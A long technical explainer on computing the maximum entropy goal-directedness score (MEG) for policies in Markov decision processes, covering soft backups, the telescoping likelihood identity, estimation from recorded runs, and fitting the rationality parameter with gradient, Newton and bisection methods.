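The argument holds only if every state has the same number of actions. If B had four worthless actions instead of two, the soft backup would lower the probability of "go" to 0.48, while mellowmax would leave it at 0.65. Neu and colleagues study a more general backup that weights each action's exponential by that action's probability under a reference policy and penalises departures from that policy. Mellowmax is the case where the reference policy is uniform. The entropy of the action distribution in a state equals log |A| minus its divergence from uniform, so maximising entropy is equivalent to staying close to uniform only when |A| is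 the same in every state.

For the argument to hold, every state the agent could be in at a given time must also have the same number of decisions left. In the earlier problem where one action ends the run early, setting the finished run's value to 0 made the longer option more likely under log-sum-exp, even at β = 0. Mellowmax gives both options probability 1/2, which matches MEG. An absorbing state with |A| unrewarded actions has a mellowmax value of 0, so setting finished runs to 0 is the same as continuing them to the horizon. In code that lets runs stop early, subtracting log |A| in every backup is therefore a one-line alternative to adding the absorbing state.

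The "mellowmax policy" can also differ from the soft-optimal policy. As *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* explains, the mellowmax operator doesn't directly represent a policy, and the published conversion searches numerically for a separate temperature in each state. The search finds the softmax policy whose plain average value equals the mellowmax value. At A, this policy takes the better action with probability 0.620, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.49, while the soft-optimal policy takes it with probability 0.731. Applying the softmax with the original β to the mellowmax values gives the soft-optimal policy without a search.

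### Path-based maximum entropy

The 2008 taxi model gave every complete path a weight. Its natural extension to random transitions multiplies exp(β × utility) by the probabilities of the chance outcomes along the path. Without discounting, the recursion is

$$x(s,a)=\beta r(s,a)+\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{W(s')},$$

where the soft backup has the plain expectation of W(s′). The difference is small in the two-step example, but it can be disastrous when the stakes are high.

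Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a risky path, simplified from an example in Ziebart's thesis. A long route always reaches the goal, which gives a reward of 1. A shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. If the choice of route is treated as a single decision with β = 1, the path-based weights are e for the long route and ½e + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰ for the shortcut. The second term is negligible, so the shortcut has probability 1/3. The causal backup instead uses the shortcut's expected reward of −49.5, which is 50.5 lower than the long route's, so the shortcut's probability is about e^(−50.5), or 10⁻²².

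The path-based model treats chance outcomes as partly up to the agent, so relying on the lucky outcome lowers a path's log weight by only log 2 here, and the size of the possible loss hardly matters. If the prize at the end of the shortcut were 10 instead of 1, the model would give the lucky path a probability above 99.9%, although no policy can produce that path more than half the time.

Fitting β doesn't help, because the probability of gambling stays at 1/3 as β grows. The safe route and the lucky outcome have equal rewards, so their weights grow together. The path-based family therefore doesn't contain the optimal policy. An agent that always takes the safe route has a MEG of log 2 ≈ 0.69, but the best path-based prediction gives that route a probability of only 2/3, which scores 0.29.

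When transitions are deterministic, there is only one next state to average over, so the logarithm cancels the exponential and the two recursions are identical. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) notes this equivalence and criticises both models. Mai, Chan and Jaillet object to the equal split among three routes when two of them differ only in a short final stretch, and they prefer the 50/25/25 split that hard backups followed by a softmax happen to produce. Their own model varies the entropy term by state, and it predicted taxi routes better than the standard model. This is a reasonable criticism of maximum entropy as a model of drivers, but a score that used their model would no longer be MEG.

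### Which procedures MEG can use

Given the theorem of MacDermott and colleagues, a substitute backup is acceptable only if it returns the soft-optimal policies. Mellowmax does so whenever all states have the same number of actions, even when runs stop early and finished runs have value 0. The path-based recursion does so when transitions are deterministic. Hard backups and the weighted average reliably do so only for a single decision, because there is nothing to back up.

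A wrong procedure is hard to spot from the scores, because all of these families include uniform choice at β = 0, so the best fit never scores below zero and the result looks plausible. Running the code on the two-step example with the random transition is a better test, since the correct answer is 0.577 and each of the three unsuitable procedures gives a different number. The deterministic version of the example would not detect the path-based error.

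## How do the action probabilities become a likelihood score?

Soft value iteration gives a log-probability for every action in every state at every time step. To score a policy, we average these log-probabilities over the actions the policy takes, so we need to know how often it reaches each state.

### The direct method

Let d_t(s) be the probability that the observed policy π is in state s at step t. Summed over the steps, these probabilities give the expected number of visits to s, hence the name visit frequencies. At step 0 they are just the distribution of start states. Each later set follows from the one before:

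$$d_{t+1}(s')=\sum_s\sum_a d_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The expected log-likelihood weights each of the model's log-probabilities by how often the observed policy makes that choice in that state:

$$L(\beta)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_s d_t(s)\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid s)\,\log\pi_{\beta,t}(a\mid s).$$

Adding T log |A| subtracts the uniform baseline, and the largest result over all β is MEG. In code, the forward pass and the sum fit in one loop:

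```
input: transitions P, observed policy π, model log-probabilities logq,
       start distribution d, horizon T
L = 0
for t = 0 to T-1:
    L = L + sum over s, a of d[s] * π[t,s,a] * logq[t,s,a]
    for every state s':
        d_new[s'] = sum over s, a of d[s] * π[t,s,a] * P[s'|s,a]
    d = d_new
return L
```

The visit frequencies have to come from the observed policy, because using the model's own frequencies would test the predictions in states that the observed agent may never enter. At infinite β, some actions have a log-probability of minus infinity. If the observed policy never takes such an action, its term should be 0, but most programming languages return "not a number" for 0 times infinity.

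Consider two agents in the earlier two-step example, where "go" leads to a choice between 1 and 0 at A, and "stay" leads to two worthless actions at B. The first agent always goes and then flips a coin at A. The second flips a coin for its first move, but takes the better action whenever it finds itself at A. At B both choose at random. With β = log 3, the model goes with probability 2/3 and takes the better action at A with probability 3/4. The direct method gives:

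| Agent | First decision | Second decision | Expected log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes, then flips a coin | −0.405 | −0.837 | −1.242 |
| Flips a coin, then takes the better action | −0.752 | −0.490 | −1.242 |

The model predicts the first agent's first move well and its second move badly. The reverse is true for the second agent, but their total likelihood scores are equal.

### The telescoping identity

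To see why the totals agree, write out one log-probability using the scaled recursion. Without discounting,

$$\log\pi_{\beta,t}(a\mid s)=\beta\,r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[W_{t+1}(s')]-W_t(s).$$

Now average over the observed policy's behaviour and add up the steps. The expected value of W at step 1 enters with a plus sign from the first decision and with a minus sign from the second, so it cancels. The same happens at every later step. Only the first W survives, because W is 0 after the last decision:

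$$L(\beta)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}[W_0(s_0)].$$

This is the earlier divergence identity rearranged, since a policy's entropy plus its divergence from the model equals the negative of its expected log-likelihood under the model. Gleave and Toyer derive it by the same cancellation and use it to prove that fitting reward weights by maximum likelihood gives the same answer as solving their constrained entropy problem.

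Both agents above have an expected utility of ½, and W at the start is log(4 + 2) = log 6. The identity gives ½ log 3 − log 6 = −1.242 for each of them, which matches the table.

In this identity, the observed policy enters only through its expected utility, which doesn't depend on β. One forward pass computes the expected utility, and each new β then needs only a backward pass to find W at the start. Running the direct method once is still worthwhile, because the two answers should agree to rounding error. If they don't, the code usually has a wrong time index, a wrong backup or a reward that the two calculations treat differently.

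### Only the expected utility matters

When the utility function is known, the score depends on the policy only through its expected utility u. This is why the earlier mouse with a bias towards the left scored 0.19, the same as the steady 0.8 mouse.

This leads to a simpler formula for MEG. Take any u strictly between the worst and best attainable levels, and let π* be the soft-optimal policy that reaches it, with rationality parameter β*. Replace the observed policy with π*. The expected utility hasn't changed, so no model in the family changes its log-likelihood. But the best possible predictor of π* is π* itself, and its expected log-likelihood on its own behaviour is minus its causal entropy. The best β is therefore β*, and

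$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=T\log|A|-H(\pi^*).$$

The gradient in β is zero when the two expected utilities match, which leads to the same conclusion. MEG is the entropy of uniform choice minus the entropy of the soft-optimal policy with the same expected utility as the policy being measured. For the 0.8 mouse this is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193, matching the direct calculation of 0.19. For the two agents it is 1.386 − 1.242 = 0.144.

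The score is the least randomness that any policy must lose to perform as well, or as badly, as the observed policy. The observed policy may have lost much more. For example, the agent that always goes and then flips a coin has a causal entropy of only 0.693, against 1.242 for π*, but its extra regularity does not raise its score.

In the two-step example, the score varies with expected utility as follows.

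| Expected utility | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 0.288 |
| 0.25 (uniform choice) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | log 3 | 0.144 |
| 0.75 | log 9 | 0.549 |
| 1 | ∞ | 1.386 |

The curve has this shape in every problem where the agent's choices affect utility. For a fixed β, the identity makes the log-likelihood a straight line in u with slope β, and the score at each u is the height of the highest line there. The curve therefore bends upwards, touching zero at the utility of uniform choice and rising on both sides. Its slope at each point is the best β, which increases with u, so the last quarter of a unit of utility adds 0.837 to the score here, while the quarter just above uniform choice adds 0.144.

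The formula also holds when β is ∞ or −∞, as long as π* is the limit of the soft-optimal policies. In their proof, MacDermott and colleagues describe that limit as an even split among the best actions (or the worst ones, for −∞). That description is correct for a single decision but not always for several. In the top row of the table, three paths are equally worthless, one through A and two through B. The limit gives each path probability 1/3, so the model goes through B twice as often as through A, and its entropy is log 3 ≈ 1.10. An even split at the first decision has an entropy of 1.04, so it isn't the maximum entropy policy. Code that handles infinite β as a special case should count the tied continuations or, more simply, use a large finite β.

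### Equal scores for different behaviour

It may seem wrong that two agents get the same score when one knows where to go but not what to do there, and the other has the opposite problem. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a similar case with a mouse in a grid where a black hole replaces the cheese. Whichever way the mouse moves, it ends up in the black hole, so every policy should score 0, as in their grid with no cheese. They are unsure whether every policy would score 0, because a modeller could represent the mouse's choices as leading to different states with the same utility.

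For a known utility function, the identity resolves that doubt, because splitting an outcome into several states of equal utility leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged. The representation matters only when the utility function assigns the states different values. It is harder to dismiss their broader conclusion that such a score indicates how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure of goal-directedness.

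MacDermott and colleagues claim less for the score than this criticism assumes. They treat it as a measure of evidence and accept that a policy may be goal-directed even if the chosen variables don't show it. On that reading, equal scores are reasonable, because getting the reward half the time is equally strong evidence of pursuing it, whichever half of the job the agent does well.

A different utility function can separate the two agents. Suppose reaching A is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0. The agent that always goes gets the highest possible utility, which two of the four paths achieve, so it scores log 4 − log 2 = 0.693. The agent that flips a coin at the start does no better than uniform choice and scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG by taking the maximum over a class of utility functions. They point out that the class can't be too rich, because every deterministic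 policy gets the maximum score if the class includes utilities defined over the agent's own actions and is expressive enough.

Conversely, nearly identical policies can get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues note that two policies may differ only in the start state and then spend their time in different parts of the environment. For example, an environment might have two rooms, each offering ten two-way choices in which the correct action earns 1. An agent chooses perfectly in the left room and at random in the right one. Its score is 10 log 2 ≈ 6.93 if it starts by entering the left room and 0 if it enters the right. The two policies differ only in which room they enter, but the score weights choices by how often the agent visits them, so only the choices in that room count. To find out how the agent would act in the room it avoids, one has to start it there and compute a second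 score.

### Scores from sampled trajectories

So far the observed policy has been a known table of probabilities, but often only recordings of the agent's actions are available. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues replace the expectation with an average over complete trajectories. They add up the model's log-probabilities for the actions the agent took in each trajectory, then average these sums across trajectories. The recordings replace only the observed policy, so computing the model still requires the transition probabilities or the ability to run other policies in the environment.

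This average, which "Measuring Goal-Directedness" calls an unbiased and consistent estimate of MEG, is unbiased for any β chosen in advance. If the same runs also select β, it is biased upwards, because the best β for a finite sample partly fits chance variation in that sample. A mouse that flips coins has a MEG of 0, but if we record ten trials and fit β to them, the average estimate is 0.053 per trial. This bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trials, so the estimate is still consistent. Fitting β on some runs and scoring it on others removes the upward bias, but the expected score is then slightly below the true one. This method also needs a limit on β, because ten successes in the first batch would push β to infinity, and one failure in the second would then make the score minus infinity.

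The identity suggests a second estimator, β times the average recorded return minus W at the start. With deterministic transitions and a fixed start state, the two estimators agree on every run, since a run's probability is then exp(β × utility) divided by exp(W_0). With random transitions, they agree only on average. For a single run without discounting,

$$\sum_t\log\pi_{\beta,t}(a_t\mid s_t)=\beta U-W_0(s_0)+\sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}(s')\mid s_t,a_t]-W_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\Big).$$

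Each term in the last sum compares the expected value after an action, under the model, with the value of the state that actually followed. The term is negative when that state's value is higher than expected and positive when it is lower. These terms are zero on average, but their sum over a finite set of runs generally isn't. Gleave and Toyer warn about this step but consider the identity a reasonable approximation for a large enough set of demonstrations.

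In the version of the two-step example where "go" reaches A only half the time, W at β = 1 is 1.313 at A, 0.693 at B and 1.553 at the start.

| Run | Sum of log-probabilities | β × return − W_0 |
|---|---|---|
| "Go", reaches A, takes the better action | −0.863 | −0.553 |
| "Go", reaches B, takes either action | −1.243 | −1.553 |

The estimates differ by 0.310 in each row, in opposite directions, and the two transitions are equally likely.

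High stakes make the noise much worse. Suppose an agent can take a free lottery ticket that pays 10 half the time, or do nothing. At β = 1, the model takes the ticket with probability 0.993, so taking it has a log-probability of −0.007 whether or not the ticket wins. The second estimator gives about +5 for a winning run and −5 for a losing one, but a log-probability can't be positive. The direct sum is usually the better choice for recorded data because it scores the agent's decisions without crediting the agent for luck. The second estimator is still useful when the recordings contain only returns and start states, or when a separate calculation gives the expected utility exactly.

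The steps within a run aren't independent, since each state depends on the one before. A standard error that treats 100 runs of 50 steps as 5,000 independent observations can therefore be badly wrong. It is safer to compute one total per run and measure the spread across the 100 totals. Belomestny and colleagues study the harder case of a single long recording, which they model as a Markov chain, and derive error bounds that allow for the dependence.

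### Discounted problems

With a discount factor below 1, each backup multiplies the next state's value by γ, so the cancellation fails unless the log-probabilities shrink at the same rate. Gleave and Toyer therefore weight the log-probability at step t by γ^t. They call the result the discounted likelihood:

$$L_\gamma(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}[W(s_0)].$$

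For the direct method with an infinite horizon and a stationary observed policy, the visit frequencies need the same weights. They solve a set of linear equations,

$$d(s')=d_0(s')+\gamma\sum_s\sum_a d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where d_0 is the start distribution. They add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the uniform baseline is −log |A|/(1 − γ).

Gleave and Toyer note that the discounted likelihood isn't a normalised probability. Weighting a log-probability by γ^t is the same as raising the probability to the power γ^t, which pushes it towards 1. With γ = 0.9, a probability of 0.5 at step 10 becomes 0.785. If a state has two actions, each with probability 0.5, their weighted probabilities at that step sum to 1.57 instead of 1.

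If discounting represents, as before, a constant risk of "death" at each step, the agent is still alive at step t with probability γ^t. The discounted sum is then the ordinary expected log-likelihood of the actions the agent takes before it dies. After death every model chooses uniformly, so those steps add nothing once the baseline is subtracted. All the earlier results hold with discounted utility and discounted entropy in place of the undiscounted ones.

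Many programs instead compute the ordinary log-likelihood of a stationary discounted policy, with equal weight on every step. One of the methods that Belomestny and colleagues describe for recovering a reward maximises an average of this kind (with a penalty on the reward). As a measure of fit to recorded actions it is perfectly legitimate, but it doesn't telescope. Over T steps, the expected value is

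$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}[W(s_0)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[W(s_T)]-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_\pi[W(s_t)].$$

The last two terms depend on which states the agent visits, so policies with the same return can get different scores.

For example, suppose an agent chooses once between two rooms and then stays there forever. In the first room, one action earns 1 and the other −1, while in the second both earn 0. One agent enters the first room, another enters the second, and both then choose actions uniformly at random, so each has an expected return of 0. At β = 1, the model's log-probabilities average −1.127 per step in the first room and −0.693 in the second, a difference of 0.434. With γ = 0.9, the log-probability of choosing the first room is 3.90 higher than that of choosing the second. Under discounted weights, the first agent's lower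 log-probabilities inside the room exactly cancel this advantage, so both agents have the same expected score. Under equal weights, the advantage is gone after nine steps in the room, and the first agent's expected score then falls further below the second's with every step.

MacDermott and colleagues define MEG without discounting. Applying their definition literally to a discounted utility function discounts the rewards but not the entropy. This is equivalent to an undiscounted backup with reward γ^t r(s, a) at step t. The identity then holds with equal weights on all the log-probabilities, but the model is no longer stationary, because it drifts towards uniform choice as the remaining rewards shrink. Scores from this version can't be compared with scores from the discounted likelihood, even for the same policy and γ.

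## How is the temperature fitted, and when does the fit go wrong?

The score uses the β whose soft-optimal policy best predicts the observed one. β is a better variable to search over than the temperature, 1/β, because β passes smoothly through 0, where choice is uniform, while the temperature jumps between infinity and minus infinity there.

### Algorithm 1

MacDermott and colleagues find β by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves β in the direction that raises the expected log-likelihood. Their Algorithm 1 does the following:

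```
input: MDP, observed policy π
choose a starting β and a learning rate α
repeat:
    run soft value iteration at the current β
    apply the softmax to get the model policy π_β
    g = (expected utility of π) - (expected utility of π_β)
    β = β + α * g
until convergence
return expected log-likelihood of π under π_β, minus the uniform baseline
```

The search raises β if the observed policy has a higher expected utility than the model policy, because the model is then too error-prone, and lowers β if the observed policy's expected utility is lower. It ends when the two expected utilities match.

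To see why g is the gradient, start from the telescoping identity, L(β) = βu − E[W_0(s_0)], where u is the observed policy's expected utility. The first term has slope u. For the second, differentiate the scaled backup with respect to β:

$$\frac{dx(s,a)}{d\beta}=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\frac{dW(s')}{d\beta}\Big],\qquad \frac{dW(s)}{d\beta}=\sum_a\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{dx(s,a)}{d\beta}.$$

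These are the ordinary equations for evaluating a policy, with no entropy in them. So dW/dβ is the expected utility that π_β earns from state s onwards, written V_β(s) below, and dx/dβ is what it earns after first taking action a, written Q_β(s, a). Write u_β for the average of V_β over start states. The gradient is then

$$L'(\beta)=u-u_\beta.$$

Gleave and Toyer carry out the same calculation for any differentiable parameters of the reward function, of which β is the simplest case.

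### Concavity and curvature

MacDermott and colleagues note that the log-likelihood L is concave in β, so gradient ascent has no lower peak to get stuck on. L is concave because it is a straight line in β minus a convex function, the average of W_0 over start states. That average is the largest value of βE[U] + H that any policy can reach. For each policy, this expression is a straight line in β whose slope is the policy's expected utility, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex.

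The amount of curvature is also useful. The log-probability of an action is x − W, so its derivative in β is

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\log\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=Q_\beta(s,a)-V_\beta(s)=A_\beta(s,a).$$

This difference is the action's ordinary advantage, the amount by which it beats the policy's average choice in that state. Raising β therefore shifts probability towards actions that are better than average for an agent of the current skill. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, derive the same equation and show that the soft-optimal policies, taken in order of increasing β, trace the path of a natural policy gradient method with infinitely small steps. (Natural policy gradient is a standard way of improving a policy on reward alone.)

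A small rise in β thus changes each action probability in proportion to π_β × A_β. In a given state, this changes expected utility in proportion to the sum of π_β A_β Q_β over actions. Because advantages average to zero under the policy, that sum equals the average squared advantage. Adding up all the states the model visits gives

$$L''(\beta)=-\frac{du_\beta}{d\beta}=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A_\beta(s_t,a_t)^2\Big].$$

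The curvature is zero only if none of the agent's choices affects expected utility. In every other problem, L has at most one peak.

In the two-step example at β = 0, the first move has advantages of ±0.25 and the choice at A has advantages of ±0.5. The model reaches A half the time, so the expected sum of squared advantages is 0.0625 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.1875.

Without discounting, this sum is the part of the variance in utility that comes from the agent's own choices. The variance of simulated returns overestimates it because that variance also includes luck. For example, the earlier lottery ticket pays 10 half the time. At β = 1, the variance of the return is 25 but the true curvature has size 0.17, so the estimate is about 150 times too large.

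A single backward pass can compute everything exactly. Alongside W, it carries the model's utility V and the accumulated squared advantage C:

```
input: P, r, γ, horizon T, start distribution d0, β,
       expected utility u of the observed policy
W[s] = V[s] = C[s] = 0 for every state s
for t = T-1 down to 0:
    for every state s:
        for every action a:
            x[a] = β * r[s,a] + γ * sum over s' of P[s'|s,a] * W[s']
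            q[a] =     r[s,a] + γ * sum over s' of P[s'|s,a] * V[s']
            c[a] =              γ * sum over s' of P[s'|s,a] * C[s']
        W_new[s] = log(sum over a of exp(x[a]))
        p[a]     = exp(x[a] - W_new[s]) for every action a
        V_new[s] = sum over a of p[a] * q[a]
        C_new[s] = sum over a of p[a] * ((q[a] - V_new[s])^2 + c[a])
    W, V, C = W_new, V_new, C_new
likelihood = β * u - sum over s of d0[s] * W[s]
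gradient   =     u - sum over s of d0[s] * V[s]
curvature  =       - sum over s of d0[s] * C[s]
```

### Newton steps and bisection

The gradient always decreases as β rises, so fitting β means finding where the gradient crosses zero. A fixed learning rate works poorly for this. If the rate is too small, the search is slow, and if it exceeds 2 divided by the magnitude of the curvature at the peak, the search overshoots and never settles. The right rate depends on the problem and on the units of the reward.

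Newton's method moves β by the gradient of L divided by the absolute value of its curvature. If L were a parabola, this would reach the peak in one step.

For example, suppose an agent in the two-step example goes to A with probability 0.8 and then takes the better action with probability 0.8, so its expected utility is 0.64. The model's expected utility is e^β/(e^β + 3). Newton's method from β = 0 proceeds as follows.

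| Newton steps taken | β | Model's expected utility | Gradient | Curvature | Score at this β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.390 | −0.188 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.080 | 0.727 | −0.087 | −0.198 | 0.319 |
| 2 | 1.639 | 0.632 | 0.008 | −0.233 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 1.674 | 0.640 | 0.000 | −0.230 | 0.337 |

The exact answer is β = log(16/3) ≈ 1.674, with a score of 0.337. The fitted model goes to A with probability 0.76 and takes the better action there with probability 0.84. Neither matches the agent's 0.8, but their product is 0.64, the same as the agent's 0.8 × 0.8.

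Gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 takes 28 steps to get within 0.001 of the best β, while Newton's method takes three. Much of that precision is unnecessary because L is flat at its peak, where an error of 0.01 in β lowers L by only about 0.00001.

Newton's method can fail badly from a poor starting point. At a starting value of β = 5, the modeled agent is almost perfectly rational, so the curvature is tiny and the first step takes β to about −12.5. The curvature there is even smaller, and the next step takes β to roughly half a million.

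Bisection avoids this. It first compares u with the expected utility of uniform choice. If u is higher, the best β is positive, so the search tries 1, 2, 4 and so on until the gradient turns negative. It then halves the interval repeatedly, keeping the half in which the gradient changes sign. In the example, the gradient is positive at 1 and negative at 2, and ten halvings bring the interval below 0.001. The best general method takes the Newton step if it stays inside the current interval and bisects if it doesn't.

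Concavity also bounds the error in the MEG estimate. The score at any β is a lower bound on MEG, and the tangent line at the lower end of the interval, extended to the upper end, gives an upper bound. The search can stop when the two bounds are close enough.

### When the best β is infinite

If the observed agent is perfect, with an expected utility of 1, no finite β matches that utility, so the gradient is always positive and β grows without limit. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Algorithm 1 then converges towards the score but never reaches it.

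The convergence is slow. For the perfect agent, the gradient is 3/(e^β + 3), which is close to 3e^(−β) once β is large. Each step therefore adds less than the one before, and after k steps β is only about log(3αk). The score at a given β falls short by log(1 + 3e^(−β)), or about 3e^(−β), so the shortfall after k steps is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\alpha k}.$$

With a learning rate of 1, a thousand steps bring β to 8.0 and leave the score 0.001 below its true value of 1.386. Getting within a millionth of that value takes about a million steps. Newton's method is much faster because each step in the tail adds about 1 to β and divides the shortfall by about e. It gets within a millionth in twelve steps from β = 0.

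Müller and Cayci show that discounted problems behave similarly. As β grows, the soft-optimal policy's expected utility approaches the best attainable level at the rate e^(−Δβ), apart from polynomial factors, where Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and a suboptimal action in the same state. Earlier bounds on the shortfall were only proportional to the temperature. Under the exponential rate, the score shortfall after k steps of gradient ascent is about 1/(αΔ²k), so a problem with Δ = 0.1 needs about 100 times as many steps as one with Δ = 1 to reach the same shortfall.

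### Computing the endpoint exactly

Checking first whether the best β is infinite is simpler than increasing β without limit. An ordinary backward pass, which takes the maximum over actions, gives the highest attainable utility. If the observed policy reaches that utility, the best β is infinite, and the exact score can be computed in two steps.

First, use the hard pass to list the optimal actions in each state at each time step, allowing a small tolerance so that rounding errors don't break ties. Then run a soft backward pass in which every reward is zero and only those actions are available:

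$$N(s)=\log\sum_{a\in\mathrm{Opt}(s)}\exp\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[N(s')]\big),\qquad \pi_\infty(a\mid s)=\exp\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[N(s')]-N(s)\big).$$

N(s) is the most entropy an agent can have from s onwards without giving up any utility. The score is T log |A| minus the average of N over start states. In the two-step example, only one path is optimal, so N is 0 everywhere and the score is 2 log 2 = 1.386.

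The soft pass also handles ties correctly. If both actions at B were instead worth 1, like the better action at A, "stay" would have two optimal continuations and "go" would have one. The soft pass would then give N(A) = 0 and N(B) = log 2, so the limiting policy would stay with probability 2/3 and go with probability 1/3.

The even split in the proof by MacDermott and colleagues, which Belomestny and colleagues also mention in passing, would be correct if the values in the exponent stayed fixed as β grew, but the soft values also depend on β. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the soft values approach the ordinary optimal values with an error of order 1/β, but the softmax multiplies that error by β, so its effect on the probabilities need not vanish.

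A program that used the even split would give wrong scores. Every optimal policy in the modified example has the same expected utility and should score log 4 − log 3 = 0.288. Under the even split, an agent that always goes and then takes the better action would score 0.693, and one that always stays would score 0.

The effect can be much larger over a long horizon. Jhaveri and colleagues ran a learning algorithm on a problem with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9. As the temperature fell, the learned policy in one state settled on a single action, even though both were optimal. The other action keeps some probability under the formula for N, but with these settings the odds against it can reach 2⁹, or 512 to 1.

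Jhaveri and colleagues also give a method that does converge to the even split. It computes the soft values at one temperature and applies the softmax at a higher one, with the ratio of the first temperature to the second shrinking to zero. This method suits someone who wants variety in every state, but MEG does not use the policies it produces.

The central theorem of MacDermott and colleagues still holds, because it requires only that the limit be the maximum entropy policy among the optimal policies. Müller and Cayci prove this for discounted problems. For a finite horizon, it follows from the soft pass, which maximises entropy over exactly the optimal policies.

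### Negative β and the scale of the rewards

The same method also fits a policy that does worse than uniform choice. The gradient of L at β = 0 is then negative, so the search moves to negative β, where L is also concave. At β = −∞, the hard pass takes the minimum over actions instead of the maximum.

Code that stores log β to keep β positive can't represent these policies, so their scores shrink to 0. The scaled recursion is the better choice here because the search naturally starts at β = 0.

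Since β and the rewards enter the backup only as a product, multiplying the rewards by a negative constant reverses the sign of the best β. Adding a constant to the utility of every run does not affect the best β. Kang describes the economists' version, which fixes the scale of the random shocks at 1, so the reward scale takes the place of β.

A fitted β therefore means little on its own. If two agents' rewards are measured in different units, an agent with β = 2 is not more goal-directed than one with β = 1 just because its β is higher, though their scores can still be compared.

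Rescaling the rewards doesn't change the exact score, but it can change the score Algorithm 1 reports. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the gradient 10 times as large and the best β a tenth as large, so the same learning rate acts as if it were 100 times larger. Shrinking the rewards has the opposite effect. If the better action at A is worth 0.01 instead of 1, the gradient for a perfect agent at β = 0 is only 0.0075. A program that stops when β changes by less than 0.01 would stop at once and report a score near 0, when the true score is 1.386. Newton's method avoids this problem because its steps rescale along with β, and the exact endpoint is also unaffected.

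### When the log-likelihood is not concave

The proof of concavity relies on the telescoping identity, which requires exact averages over chance outcomes. With a small set of recorded runs, the log-likelihood of the recorded actions can have more than one peak. Its gradient is the sum of the model's advantages for the actions the agent took, and those advantages can change sign as β changes.

We can modify the version of the two-step example in which "go" reaches A only half the time by making the worse action at A worth −3 instead of 0. We have one recorded run, in which the agent goes and lands in B. If β is small and positive, the model agent would probably choose the worse action at A, so going looks like a mistake. If β is large, the model agent would choose the better action at A, so going looks sensible. If β is very negative, the model agent prefers the −3, so going looks sensible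 again.

The log-likelihood is lowest at β ≈ 0.27 and rises in both directions towards the same limit. Gradient ascent therefore drives β towards minus infinity if it starts at β = 0 and towards plus infinity if it starts at β = 1.

If the recorded average replaces the observed policy's expected utility, Algorithm 1 instead fits β on this run by matching the model's utility to the recorded return of 0. This problem is still concave, but its solution is β ≈ 0.27, where the log-likelihood of the recorded actions is lowest. The algorithm's final line then returns a score of −0.03, even though the best score over all β can't be negative.

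One run is far too little data, and the two objectives converge as the recorded transitions approach their true frequencies. With small samples, evaluating the recorded log-likelihood on a grid of β values is safest, and it takes little compute for a single parameter. Newton's method should use the model's curvature from the backward pass, because the second derivative of the recorded log-likelihood can be positive, and dividing by it would then move β toward lower likelihood.

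Concavity can also fail without sampling if the model is a discounted stationary policy and the likelihood weights every step equally. In the earlier two-room example with γ = 0.9, the actions in one room earn 1 and −1 forever, and both actions in the other earn 0. An agent enters the first room and then acts at random, so its expected return is 0, the same as under uniform choice. The discounted likelihood has its single peak at β = 0, where the score is 0.

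Any nonzero β, positive or negative, gives the first room a higher probability under the model than β = 0 does. If the choice of room and one action inside it are weighted equally, the log-likelihood has two peaks, at β ≈ 0.71 and β ≈ −0.71, both 0.34 higher than its value at 0. The gradient at 0 is zero, so a search that starts there stops immediately, even though 0 is a local minimum. Using the discounted weights makes the log-likelihood concave again.

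### Fitting the utility function too

If the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions U_θ, where θ stands for adjustable parameters such as the weights of a neural network. Their Algorithm 2 adds a second update to the loop, which moves θ in the direction

$$g_\theta=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla_\theta U_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\nabla_\theta U_\theta].$$

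This raises the utility of outcomes that the observed policy reaches more often than the model does, and lowers the utility of those it reaches less often.

The listing needs two corrections. It updates θ from the current value of β instead of from θ, which is clearly a slip. More importantly, it omits a factor of β from the gradient for θ. The exact gradient is β times g_θ, because β multiplies the utility everywhere in the likelihood. If β is positive, the omission only changes the effective learning rate, but if β is negative, θ moves the wrong way and the fit gets worse.

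The simplest remedy is often to fix β at 1. This loses nothing if the class contains every multiple of each of its utility functions, because βU_θ is then also in the class. A neural network with a linear output layer has this property, since multiplying the last layer's weights and bias multiplies the output. With β fixed, the algorithm becomes the maximum likelihood method that Gleave and Toyer describe for inverse reinforcement learning. β is still needed if the class limits the size of the utilities, for example by applying a function that keeps the output between 0 and 1.

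When the utility is a weighted sum of known features, fixing β also makes the log-likelihood concave in the weights, by the same argument about straight lines. It isn't concave in β and the weights together, because the two are multiplied. If both start at zero, both exact gradients are zero, so the search never moves.
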